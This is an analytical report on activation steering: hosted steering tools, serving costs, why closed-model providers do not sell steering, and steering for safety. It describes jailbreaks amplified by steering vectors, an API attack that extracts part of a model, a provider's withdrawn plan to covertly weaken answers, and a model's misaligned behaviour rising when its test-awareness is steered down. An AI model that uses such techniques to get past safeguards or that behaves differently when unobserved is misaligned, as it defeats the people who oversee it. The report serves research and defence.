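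Anthropic later planned to use steering vectors itself on a model it serves to customers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally described hidden safeguards against requests for help with developing frontier language models. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would make the model less effective on such requests by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors or using a small fine-tuned change, and would not tell the user. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism, and that these requests now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The original plan suggests that Anthropic believed it could steer selected requests on its production servers, but doesn't prove that it ever steered a customer's request, since steering was only one of the three methods.

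### Goodfire's Ember and the limits of a menu

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a larger set of controls through its Ember API, which launched with two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the models' residual streams and let customers adjust the resulting features. According to Goodfire, customers using the basic interface sent a feature's number and a value for it. They could also describe the behavior they wanted in a short prompt, and a tool called Auto Steer would choose the features and their strengths.

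Ember also let customers steer the model conditionally. For example, a customer could raise the model's refusal feature only when another feature signaled a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training). Goodfire tested this on a public set of jailbreak prompts and claimed a drastic gain in robustness with no effect on performance, speed or cost. Its early partners included the retailer Rakuten and two AI safety companies, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

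Goodfire decided which features customers could use. According to its *Our approach to safety*, it removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior, and filtered both inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. Removing a feature prevents customers from turning it down as well as up, so a customer who wanted to suppress malicious behavior might not have had the relevant feature.

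In February 2026, Goodfire added a note to its 2024 post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, saying that it had deprecated its demo interface and API. The note gives no reason, so any explanation is a guess. One possible reason is that Goodfire had to train sparse autoencoders separately for each model, which made it hard to serve customers who, as Goodfire wrote in the post, preferred moving quickly to newer models over investing in fine-tuning. The poor results of sparse autoencoders in AxBench may also have mattered. Goodfire continued to work on interpretability, and in the same month it published a post on collecting activations from a model with a trillion weights.

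A provider also has to find steering strengths that keep the model coherent. The financial software company Ramp built a public steering tool in which users type any concept, such as "existentialism", and the server builds the vector. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Ramp's first model, Qwen 2.5 7B, sometimes switched to Mandarin mid-answer when the steering was too strong. A strength that worked for one concept could make the model incoherent for another.

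Ramp then moved to Gemma 3 27B, tested every combination of eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, and had a language model grade the 1,280 outputs. When Ramp steered five layers spread through the middle of the network, every answer was usable, even at the highest strength, 0.75. When it steered 12 neighboring late layers at a strength of 0.55, 83% of the answers were unusable. Ramp chose the five layers and three preset strengths, but ZenML notes that the test was small and its results may not apply to other models.

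### Neuronpedia accepts users' own vectors

Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, lets users steer open-weight models. According to its *Steering* documentation, the user picks a model, searches the listed features by description or uploads their own vector, and sets a strength. The site then shows the default and steered answers side by side. Users who upload a vector also specify its model, layer and default strength. In the documentation's example, a "dinosaurs" vector acts on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with a strength of 44. The hospital could upload its sycophancy vector in the same way.

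Users can choose among three ways of applying the vector. Let v have length 1, and let p be the size of the current activations along v. The first method adds the strength to p, the second multiplies p by the strength, and the third uses the strength as a ceiling for p. The rest of the activations stay the same. With a strength of 2, the results would be:

| Method | When p is 3 | When p is −1 |
|---|---|---|
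| Add | 5 | 1 |
| Multiply | 6 | −2 |
| Cap | 2 | −1 |

An activation cap changes a model's activations only when they go too far in one direction. Neuronpedia and Anthropic used one in a joint demonstration with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They report that the model gives fewer harmful, sycophantic and jailbroken answers when capped. With this demonstration, Anthropic has again helped offer hosted steering to the public, this time on Meta's model.

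Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests per hour, which is enough for an experiment but not for a busy hospital. Users can steer only the models the site hosts. Neuronpedia's *Fall update* added features for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to its catalog. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) announced software that can read and change activations at 34 points in a model. He says its speed allows Neuronpedia to host larger models and raise its limits.

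### NDIF runs users' code

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, goes further and runs users' code on shared models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes a Python program with the NNsight library as if the model were on their own computer. The program might take the output of layer 20, add a vector, let the model continue and save the answer. NNsight records these steps as an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the places in the model where they belong, and sends it to NDIF instead of running them immediately. The server inserts the operations into the model's computation and returns what the researcher asked to save.

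Users can read activations, gradients and the model's parameters, according to NDIF. The models have open weights, so the parameters are already public. There are some restrictions on users' code, and the NNsight documentation lists the Python modules that remote programs may use. A closed-model provider could use the same design but would have to block access to the parameters and limit what users can save. An NDIF policy paper cites a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for "structured access" of this kind, which would let outside researchers study frontier models without receiving them.

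Access to NDIF is free for research. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which apparently means ready to use, and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 as "warm". NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20b and says that users can load models on demand.

The hardware helps explain the two categories. NDIF has one machine with eight H200 processors and 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and six smaller machines with four A40 processors each. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so it fits only on the large machine. DeepSeek R1 needs about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so the large machine can't hold both models at once.

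The project is meant to let researchers study larger models than they can run themselves. *NDIF*, a conference abstract on the project, reports a survey of 184 recent interpretability studies. The survey found a 40% gap in performance between the models researchers commonly analyzed and frontier systems on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. NDIF narrows that gap only as far as the best open-weight models allow.

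### Keeping one customer's vector out of another's answer

A commercial provider also has to serve many customers at once from the same copy of a model. To produce a token, the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory. Companies therefore use an inference engine, a program such as vLLM that combines tokens from many requests into one batch and processes them in a single forward pass, so the weights are read only once for the whole batch. In one test with a small model, plain vLLM produced about 68 tokens per second for a single request and about 10,250 per second for a batch.

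Inside the batch, the activations form a table with one row per token. Requests join and leave as the engine runs, and a new prompt takes up many rows in its first pass but only one in each later pass. Suppose that the hospital's assistant is in the middle of an answer when another customer sends a prompt of five tokens:

| Request | Rows in one pass | Rows in the next pass |
|---|---|---|
| New customer's five-token prompt | 1–5 | 1 |
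| Hospital's answer | 6 | 2 |
| Third customer's answer | 7 | 3 |

If the software added the hospital's vector to the whole table, it would steer all three customers. It has to change row 6 in the first pass and row 2 in the next. If row i belongs to request r, the rule is

h_i becomes h_i + α_r v_r

where α_r is zero for every customer who did not ask for steering.

Steering is harder to offer for large models because engines split each layer across several processors, which must all apply the same change to the residual stream or their results will be inconsistent. Engines also save time by recording a sequence of operations on the processor and replaying it, but ordinary hooks do not run during a replay. Many servers store the results of processing a prompt for reuse. If a vector changed those results, the server must not reuse them for a customer who did not request that vector.

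### Three tools for steering in vLLM

Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, lets steering, probing and ordinary requests share a batch. Each request can specify a vector, its strength, and the layers and token positions to steer. The plug-in uses vLLM's existing record of where each request begins and ends in the batch to change only the rows belonging to that request. On a model split across processors, it adds the vector on all of them but records activations from only one, since the copies are identical.

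The plug-in's developers found it about 20% slower than plain vLLM when recording one layer's activations from a 30-billion-weight model, but eight times faster than the standard research software, Hugging Face's transformers. On Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, they used four machines to evaluate three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations in less than five minutes. Both tests measured the speed of reading activations, so steering may run at a different speed. The plug-in works only on the residual stream unless a developer edits its code.

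Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe an IBM plug-in whose configuration file names the steering vector, method, strength and layers. A single request can override these settings. Their November version builds the steering step into the engine's recorded sequence of operations, so the engine can keep replaying that sequence. They say this adds only a small overhead but give no figure.

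*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), the slides for an IBM talk in July, reports an earlier measurement on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. A demonstration took 2.67 seconds without steering, 2.71 seconds with steering through the plug-in (1.5% longer) and 25.12 seconds with steering in the standard research software. This was a single short demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how much the plug-in would slow a busy server.

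*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed speed tests. The software, from Zhejiang University, wraps each layer of a model when vLLM loads it, then intercepts the layer's output to apply the steering. It can restrict a vector to certain tokens or positions and combine several vectors. The researchers ran a 1.5-billion-weight model on one graphics card and measured how much steering reduced tokens per second. They used vectors of zeros, which take as long to add as real ones but leave the answers unchanged.

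| Steering | Batch, short answers | Batch, long answers | One request, short answers | One request, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | −10.3% | −4.2% | −10.6% | −13.6% |
| All 28 layers | −12.3% | −6.5% | −21.3% | −16.2% |
| Three vectors at all layers | −18.9% | −9.4% | −34.4% | −23.0% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize the batch results, which matter most to a company with many users. Steering slows requests more when they are run one at a time. In batches of long answers, EasySteer was still 10.8 and 22.3 times as fast as two earlier steering tools built on the standard research software. The tests used one steering setup at a time, so they don't measure how fast EasySteer would be when serving many customers with different vectors.

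Steering adds too little arithmetic to explain these losses in speed. A layer of Llama 2 7B has about 200 million weights, and each token requires at least one multiplication per weight. Scaling and adding a steering vector takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions per token, or a few thousandths of a percent of the layer's work. Most of the slowdown must come from the extra software steps, which developers can reduce with better engineering.

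The tools have very different records on large models:

| Tool | Measured cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | About 20% for recording one layer | 1 trillion weights, with probes |
| vLLM Hook | 1.5% for steering in one demonstration | 8 billion weights in IBM's examples, for detecting attacks |
| EasySteer | 4% to 19% in batches | 1.5 billion weights for speed, 8 billion for the effects of steering |

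These tests show that the basic steering operation works inside an ordinary inference engine with modest overhead, so engineering difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why closed-model providers don't sell steering. None of the tests involved a commercial service steering a frontier-sized model for thousands of customers.

### What IBM's survey of 600 papers measured

Ko and Chen also presented a survey of more than 600 papers from six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026, under a heading about a gap between research and practice. A chart lists "programmability" as 12.23% for vLLM-Eagle and 100% for IBM's own plug-in. vLLM-Eagle extracts activations with vLLM's existing features and, according to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, requires loading a second, smaller model alongside the main one.

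The slides do not define programmability. It most likely means the share of the surveyed methods that each tool could run, which would be about 73 of 600 for vLLM-Eagle. But vLLM-Eagle is a tool for extracting activations and can't steer, so it is a weak baseline. The plug-in's perfect score probably includes methods that developers could add as well as those that already work, because the November version comes with only three basic components, two for recording internal states and one for steering. Ko and colleagues do not mention the survey when they describe that version.

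The survey supports the general point that standard serving software leaves out many methods that researchers publish. Its percentages do not measure the share of papers that use steering or the share of hosting companies that offer it.

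## Why closed-model providers do not sell steering

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have explained publicly why they do not sell activation steering. The closest thing to an explanation is the sign-up form for the Beta Steering API, where Anthropic described steering as "bleeding-edge technology still in the research phase" and told testers to expect rough edges. This description and the ban on using steering to get around Claude's ethical training suggest that Anthropic was concerned about reliability and safety, but it did not say that either concern kept the API from becoming a product.

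Five explanations are plausible. Steering might work too poorly to sell, be too hard to serve, help rivals copy the model, weaken the model's safeguards, or add too little to what training and prompting already do. Several of these could be true at once.

### Whether steering works on large models

A customer who pays for a steering control needs a range of strengths that change the behavior without damaging the answer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) measured that range on small open-weight models. As the strength rose, fewer answers were steered too weakly and more were damaged, so the share of successes first grew and then shrank. The right strength also varied widely between methods and models. On two of the models, one steering method needed about 20 times the strength that difference of means needed for a similar effect. On a third model, the same method needed less than a twentieth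 of the strength it needed on the other two. A provider that added a strength slider to its API therefore could not keep the same scale for its next model.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, warns that the range of usable steering strengths may narrow as models grow, which would make steering fail on the models that customers most want. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes say that the caracara, a bird in the falcon family, is an owl. The author had Claude build a vector by completing the sentence "The caracara is a(n)" once with "owl" and once with "hawk", then taking the difference between the activations at the last word. The author asked each model what type of bird a caracara is, counted the answers that contained "owl", and tested the models on five simple Python problems at the same strengths. A strength was usable if it produced the wrong answer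 and left most of the coding ability intact.

The smaller models had the widest range of usable steering strengths. The larger ones became incoherent before they called the bird an owl, so no strength worked on them. The three smaller models showed the same pattern on two more questions, one about geography and one about planets.

This is weak evidence about steering in general. Five coding problems are a coarse measure of damage, and the first vector contrasted two wrong answers instead of a wrong answer with the right one. The author thinks a specific false fact is probably harder to steer toward than most targets, because larger models may store a well-known fact in many places. In the comments, a researcher who had tested a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion weights reported no clear decline. The hospital also has a different goal, which is for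 its assistant to hold on to facts it already knows.

Two other studies found a decline with size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 toward and away from refusing dangerous requests. They steered one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the refusing answer. With x for the number of weights in billions, they fitted the curve

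peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

which gives 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion weights. The curve also has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, so it says little about other sizes. Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in a larger model drowns out the vector. They left stronger vectors and steering at several layers for later work, and either might restore the effect. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) used steering to carry Gemma 2's performance in English over to other languages. It helped the smaller models more and was harder to keep stable in the larger ones.

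Other results show no such decline. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in a model with 160 million weights to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion, with no further gain after 2.8 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested five models with 24 to 72 billion weights and found a statistically significant effect in every one. Because the study tried only a few steering strengths on these models, it supports only the conclusion that steering still has an effect at that size, not that the effect stays equally strong. Braun and colleagues found that steering combined with a prompt controlled toxicity and readability better as Llama models grew from 1 to 8 billion weights. Part of that gain probably came from the prompt, since larger models follow instructions better.

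The best evidence about frontier models comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. To find out whether Mythos 5 behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested, Anthropic built three vectors related to that awareness and steered against each across all layers, at about 1% of the typical activation size. The loss of quality was negligible. Over 200 test scenarios, steering against one vector clearly reduced the model's remarks about being tested and increased its misaligned behavior. The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects.

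The researchers also built five control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to misaligned behavior, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These vectors changed misaligned behavior about as much as the successful vector did, or less. Anthropic can steer a frontier model without visible damage, but in this test it could not steer very precisely. A customer who bought a "less sycophantic" setting would expect it to work more often than one time in three, and to have an effect that an unrelated vector does not.

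Better methods might make steering more reliable, though the evidence is mixed. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods, none of them difference of means, on up to 36 models and found that many models showed no improvement and some got worse. But *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after small changes in the tokens and layers used to build the vector. Steering evidently needs careful tuning for each model. A provider is well placed to do this because it has the weights and can test features before selling them. Poor reliability is therefore a good reason not to accept customers' own vectors, but a weaker reason not to sell five or ten features that work.

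### Whether steering is too hard to serve

Plug-ins for standard inference engines can already steer one request in a shared batch with a modest loss of speed. Fine-tuning services also run a different change for each customer, and providers sold them for years even though using an adapter takes two extra matrix multiplications, compared with one addition for a steering vector.

Anthropic planned hidden safeguards for Fable 5 that could have used steering vectors, among other methods. The safeguards would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to the passage Willison quotes. Anthropic abandoned the plan because of public criticism, not for engineering reasons. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

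According to Anthropic, early prototypes of these safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of what it calls apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase those signs. Anthropic does not specify which of the methods the prototypes used, so steering may not have been responsible. Still, a provider that changes a reasoning model while it is working has to check hundreds of reasoning steps as well as the final answer.

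The plan for Fable 5 was also much simpler than a steering product would be. Anthropic would have chosen every change itself and applied it to very few requests, whereas a steering service might have thousands of customers with different settings. Maintenance could be the largest burden. A steering vector works only on the model it was built for, so with each release the provider would have to rebuild and retest every vector it offers, and customers would have to find new strength settings. A provider would do that work for a popular feature but probably not for a rarely used one.

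### Whether steering would help rivals copy the model

Providers already defend against copying. Fable 5, for example, has classifiers meant to detect attempts to train another model on its answers. Revealing more about a model's internals could make it easier to copy, and researchers showed in 2024 that ordinary API outputs revealed more than providers had assumed.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses the model's last step, which multiplies its final vector by one large matrix to get the token scores. If the vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 scores depends on only 4,096 numbers. Once someone has collected enough lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of lists needed to reach that point gives the model's width. The lists also determine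 the matrix itself, apart from a change of coordinates.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix for two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the figure and asked them not to publish it. The method relied on token bias, and it cost about a tenth as much when the API also returned log-probabilities. The researchers warned the affected companies before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The limits on token scores in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models may also be meant to hinder this attack.

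The researchers recovered one layer out of many. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to the others and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. But a rival may not need the weights to copy a model. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports an experiment on embedding models, which turn text into vectors that search software can compare. The experimenters collected vectors from the APIs of OpenAI and Cohere and trained their own models to imitate them accurately and at low cost. A chat model's activations are also vectors that represent text, so a provider has good reason not to return them to customers.

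With a steering menu, such as the one in Anthropic's 2024 beta, the customer picks a feature and gets text but not activations. Rivals can already collect text from the unsteered model. The menu might show them which features the provider had found, but not where those features lie in the model. A service that accepted customers' own vectors would carry more risk, especially if it also returned detailed token scores, because customers could see how each known change to the activations affected the scores. The danger of copying therefore explains why providers keep activations private, but not why they don't sell a menu.

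### Whether steering weakens safeguards

Steering can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the operator is trying to change something else. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured this side effect on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with difference-of-means vectors for traits not directly connected with refusal, such as openness, self-awareness and a tendency to hallucinate, applying each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then gave the models harmful requests, either plain or wrapped in one of two simple jailbreak texts, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was unsafe.

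On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak text, some steering vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest increase in the study was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. One Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests without steering. Steering it toward self-awareness raised the figure to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak text raised it to 80%.

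A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its vector's effect on safety. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models less safe, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the angle between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In the five models above 3 billion weights, that angle accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected one of the jailbreaks, but it explained almost none in the smallest model.

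If the overlap with r causes the damage, removing it should help. With r scaled to length 1, the operator can replace the vector v with

v − (vᵀr)r

which has no component along r. The table shows the average change in unsafe answers, up or down, with the original vectors and with the corrected ones. The jailbreak in these tests tells the model to begin its answer with a set sentence.

| Model | Original vectors | Corrected vectors |
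|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12.7 points | 10.2 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6 points | 4.7 points |

The correction removed only about a fifth of the effect in most models, so the refusal direction is only part of the cause. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a later study, also concludes that removing any single known direction is not enough. However, it found that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector can be separated, so a provider might be able to remove the harmful part before offering its vectors.

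Li and colleagues conclude that the side effects grow with model size. The table supports this only up to 14 billion weights, though with their other jailbreak the 32-billion-weight model had the largest average change. These results cast doubt on the idea that large models resist steering, because a vector that shifts unsafe answers by 20 points influences the model substantially, even if it does not produce the trait the operator wanted.

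For the hospital, subtracting the sycophancy vector would probably have the opposite side effect and make the assistant refuse more, because adding it worked against refusal. The assistant could also refuse legitimate questions, since another vector that pointed toward refusal sharply increased the share of harmless requests that the models rejected. Ali and colleagues found that Llama 2 was easier to steer away from refusing than toward it at all three sizes. They suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to the maximum level of refusal.

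In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 at low steering strength, the model still rarely helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons with every vector. The clearest increases were in milder failures, such as accepting a claim of authorization that the model could not verify.

### Screening a vector and screening a dataset

Providers sold fine-tuning for years even though it carries a risk similar to that of steering. Safety can explain why they treat steering differently only if steering is harder to control than fine-tuning.

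Providers can screen fine-tuning data more easily than steering vectors. They can read a training file, or have a classifier read it, and reject obviously harmful examples, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers has no readable meaning. Screening can still miss harmful examples, as when OpenAI's service accepted the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used.

A provider can also test the result, and a vector is easier to test than a dataset because it doesn't require training a model first. The provider can instantly measure the angle between the vector and the refusal direction, then run the steered model on a standard set of harmful requests. But steering creates many more settings to test. Tuning produces one fixed model, while a menu of 50 features with five strengths each has 250 single-feature settings and 30,625 two-feature settings. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the provider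 would have to repeat the tests with jailbreak texts, because many vectors did little harm without them.

The provider could limit the menu to a few features, cap their strengths and forbid combining them. Classifiers would still check the text of steered answers. Anthropic's beta relied on similar limits. These precautions would make a menu reasonably safe but remove much of what makes steering more flexible than a prompt.

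### Whether training and prompting leave anything to sell

Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software and AI, gives the simplest explanation in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* (2026). He calls steering a "middle class" idea. Large AI companies don't need it because they can train a model to behave as they want. Ordinary users can't access the activations, and they can do most of what they would use steering for by asking the model. For example, someone who wants shorter answers can write "respond tersely" instead of using a vector for terseness.

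Goedecke is an outsider and cites no provider's statement, but published evidence supports much of his argument. Prompting beat basic steering by a wide margin on AxBench, and its lead grew with model size. Anthropic's published steering work on Mythos 5 was an experiment to understand the model, and the company relied mainly on training to make the model behave well for customers.

He also considers what steering might do that a prompt cannot. It might add a quality that no instruction produces, such as greater intelligence, or information that would take up too much of the prompt, such as a company's entire codebase. He doubts either would work, because a change that contained so much would amount to training a new model. He expected any practical uses to become apparent within six months, by mid-November. By then developers had released several new tools for steering open-weight models,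 but no major closed-model provider seems to have started selling steering.

The argument that developers simply train the behavior they want has two weak points. First, a developer trains one model for all its customers, whose needs conflict. A hospital may want an assistant that holds firm under pressure, while a company that sells writing software may want one that gives way. A prompt can express that difference but can't finely adjust the strength of the behavior. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions, adding steering to a prompt worked better than the prompt alone. Second, in its plan for Fable 5, Anthropic wanted a change that applied only to certain requests, and considered steering as one way to get it.

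These exceptions show that some customers would benefit from steering, but it is unclear whether enough of them would pay for it, particularly if they had to choose steering strengths and repeat their tests for each new model.

### Which explanations also fit the retreat from fine-tuning

Anthropic and OpenAI have also withdrawn or are winding down hosted fine-tuning. A single explanation for both this and their decision not to sell steering is more convincing than a separate explanation for each.

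| Explanation | Does it fit the retreat from fine-tuning? | Does it explain why no provider sells a small menu? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works too poorly | No | Partly |
| It is hard to serve | Partly | Only if demand is low |
| It helps rivals copy the model | No | No |
| It weakens safeguards | Partly | Partly |
| Training and prompting are enough | Yes | Yes, for most customers |

Poor reliability is specific to steering, so it does not explain why providers have retreated from fine-tuning, which often works very well on narrow tasks such as classifying forum comments. The risk of customers copying the model does not explain it either, because customers never received the tuned weights.

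Safety could have influenced both decisions, since none of the documented services covers the most capable models. But OpenAI has let existing customers keep training for months, which it would have little reason to do if it mainly feared misuse. The gradual wind-down looks more like a response to low use, which matches the explanation OpenAI gave developers.

Google is the exception: it has added reinforcement tuning and evidently expects some customers to want more than a prompt. Those customers have tasks that can be scored, so they can measure how much the tuning helped. Most steering changes a tone or a trait, and its benefit is harder to measure and charge for.

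Low demand is therefore the best single explanation, since it fits both decisions and OpenAI has given a version of it for fine-tuning. Also, no provider has publicly shown that steering can control a frontier model precisely. Anthropic's testers could have provided evidence on both points in 2024 by showing how often the controls worked and how many developers kept using them, but the company does not seem to have published the results.

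## Safety-relevant changes that closed-model users cannot make

Some people want steering to make a model safer or to find out how safe it is, although most customers may not miss it. Safety-relevant customization is any change to a model that a deployer (an organization that offers the model to users, as the hospital does) or an evaluator (someone who tests it) makes to reduce harmful behavior or measure it better. The change can use any method, so it includes a hospital rewriting its prompt to make the assistant less sycophantic. Other safety-relevant changes require access to activations or weights, and API users have better substitutes for some of these than for others.

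### Turning down a trait with a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, built from a written description of the trait. A program uses the description to generate some responses that show the trait and some that don't, then computes the vector from them, so nobody has to write the examples. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an operator can subtract the vector to suppress the trait or use it to monitor how strongly the trait is present. Like any steering vector, it requires read and write access to activations.

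Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether ready-made vectors could reduce sycophancy. From a public library they took vectors for three roles (skeptic, judge and devil's advocate), none of which came from data about sycophancy. They compared these with a difference-of-means vector built for the purpose from about 2,000 labeled questions. The models were Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. In each of 300 test questions about philosophy, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched it. The researchers measured

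s = log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer)

so a model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 80% and the other 20% has a score of 1.39.

On average, the role vectors lowered the score 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. Without steering, Gemma agreed with the user 59.7% of the time. The skeptic vector cut that by 9.6 percentage points and the purpose-built vector by 8.9. Either one brought the rate close to the roughly 50% expected from a model that ignored the user's opinion.

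The Qwen result is less convincing because random vectors of the same size also lowered Qwen's score, by 0.76 on average, while they had almost no effect on Gemma. In the example above, a drop of 0.76 would reduce the probability of the agreeing answer from 80% to 65%. Some of the effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

A vector's effect was also hard to predict from the name of its role. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy on both models, but the researchers had to add them on Gemma and subtract them on Qwen. An operator would have to test each vector on each model, and Kelkar and colleagues still needed sycophancy data to choose the strengths. On 16 factual claims, half of them false, Qwen gave the correct fact every time, both without steering and when steered toward the skeptic or the judge. The researchers did not test whether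 the vectors damaged the model's other abilities or compare them with a persona vector for sycophancy itself.

An API user's nearest substitute is an instruction, and its effect depends heavily on the wording. Two hints in the prompt worked well in the drug experiment, but in *THESIS-MoE* (2026), an instruction to answer objectively made three open-weight models 8% to 29% more sensitive to the user's opinion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which asking the model to take a third-person perspective reduced conformity in some settings. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning on synthetic data reduced agreement with users' opinions. The hospital could try several wordings and keep the best, as it would when choosing a steering strength.

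### Refusing only when a condition holds

A constant steering vector affects every request, including those that need no correction. *THESIS-MoE* reports that subtracting a constant vector reduced sycophancy but also lowered the models' performance on other tasks. Conditional steering avoids some of this damage by applying the vector only when the model's activations meet a condition.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that uses two vectors. The behavior vector v pushes the model toward refusing. The condition vector c represents a kind of request, such as harmful ones, and the software computes it by using activations from both requests of that kind and other requests. While the model reads a request, the software measures the similarity between the activations and c, and adds v only if the result is on the chosen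 side of a threshold. On Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights and little safety training, the method raised refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

The operator can also reverse the comparison. With a condition vector for health questions, the hospital's assistant would refuse everything that is not about health, including kinds of requests nobody thought to list. Lee and colleagues report that, for most of the subjects they tried, this restricted models to one subject better than a prompt did. They used small models from 2024 and earlier, though, and a current closed model would probably follow a prompt to stay on one subject much better.

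*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) later tested harder cases. It collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, another model wrote 19 variants with the same harmful aim and 10 harmless requests that shared the original's structure or its alarming words. The paper then compared always-on steering with the conditional method. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused and the share of harmless ones it answered.

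| Model | Harmful, refused: no steering | Always on | Conditional | Harmless, answered: no steering | Always on | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% | 95.6% | 82.5% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 82.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% | 89.9% | 67.5% | 99.2% | 63.2% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 88.4% | 81.5% | 97.1% | 47.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 87.1% | 58.5% | 98.8% | 28.4% | 76.8% |

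Conditional steering preserved many more harmless answers on every model but let more harmful requests through. On Llama, the conditionally steered model still failed to answer more than a quarter of the harmless requests, although its MMLU score fell by less than a tenth of a point. A hospital, whose patients often have innocent reasons to use words like "overdose", would miss this problem if it checked only a general test like MMLU. A newer method that adjusts the strength of steering to the request did better on Qwen, refusing 92.5% of the harmful requests and answering 94.2% of the harmless ones. On Llama, the same method preserved only 73.8% of the harmless answers.

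For plain refusal, an API user has a good substitute for steering: checking each request with a separate classifier and returning a fixed refusal when the classifier flags it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that steering triggered by a detector performed only as well as a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector. Their detector read activations, while an API user's classifier can read only text, so the two may not be equally accurate.

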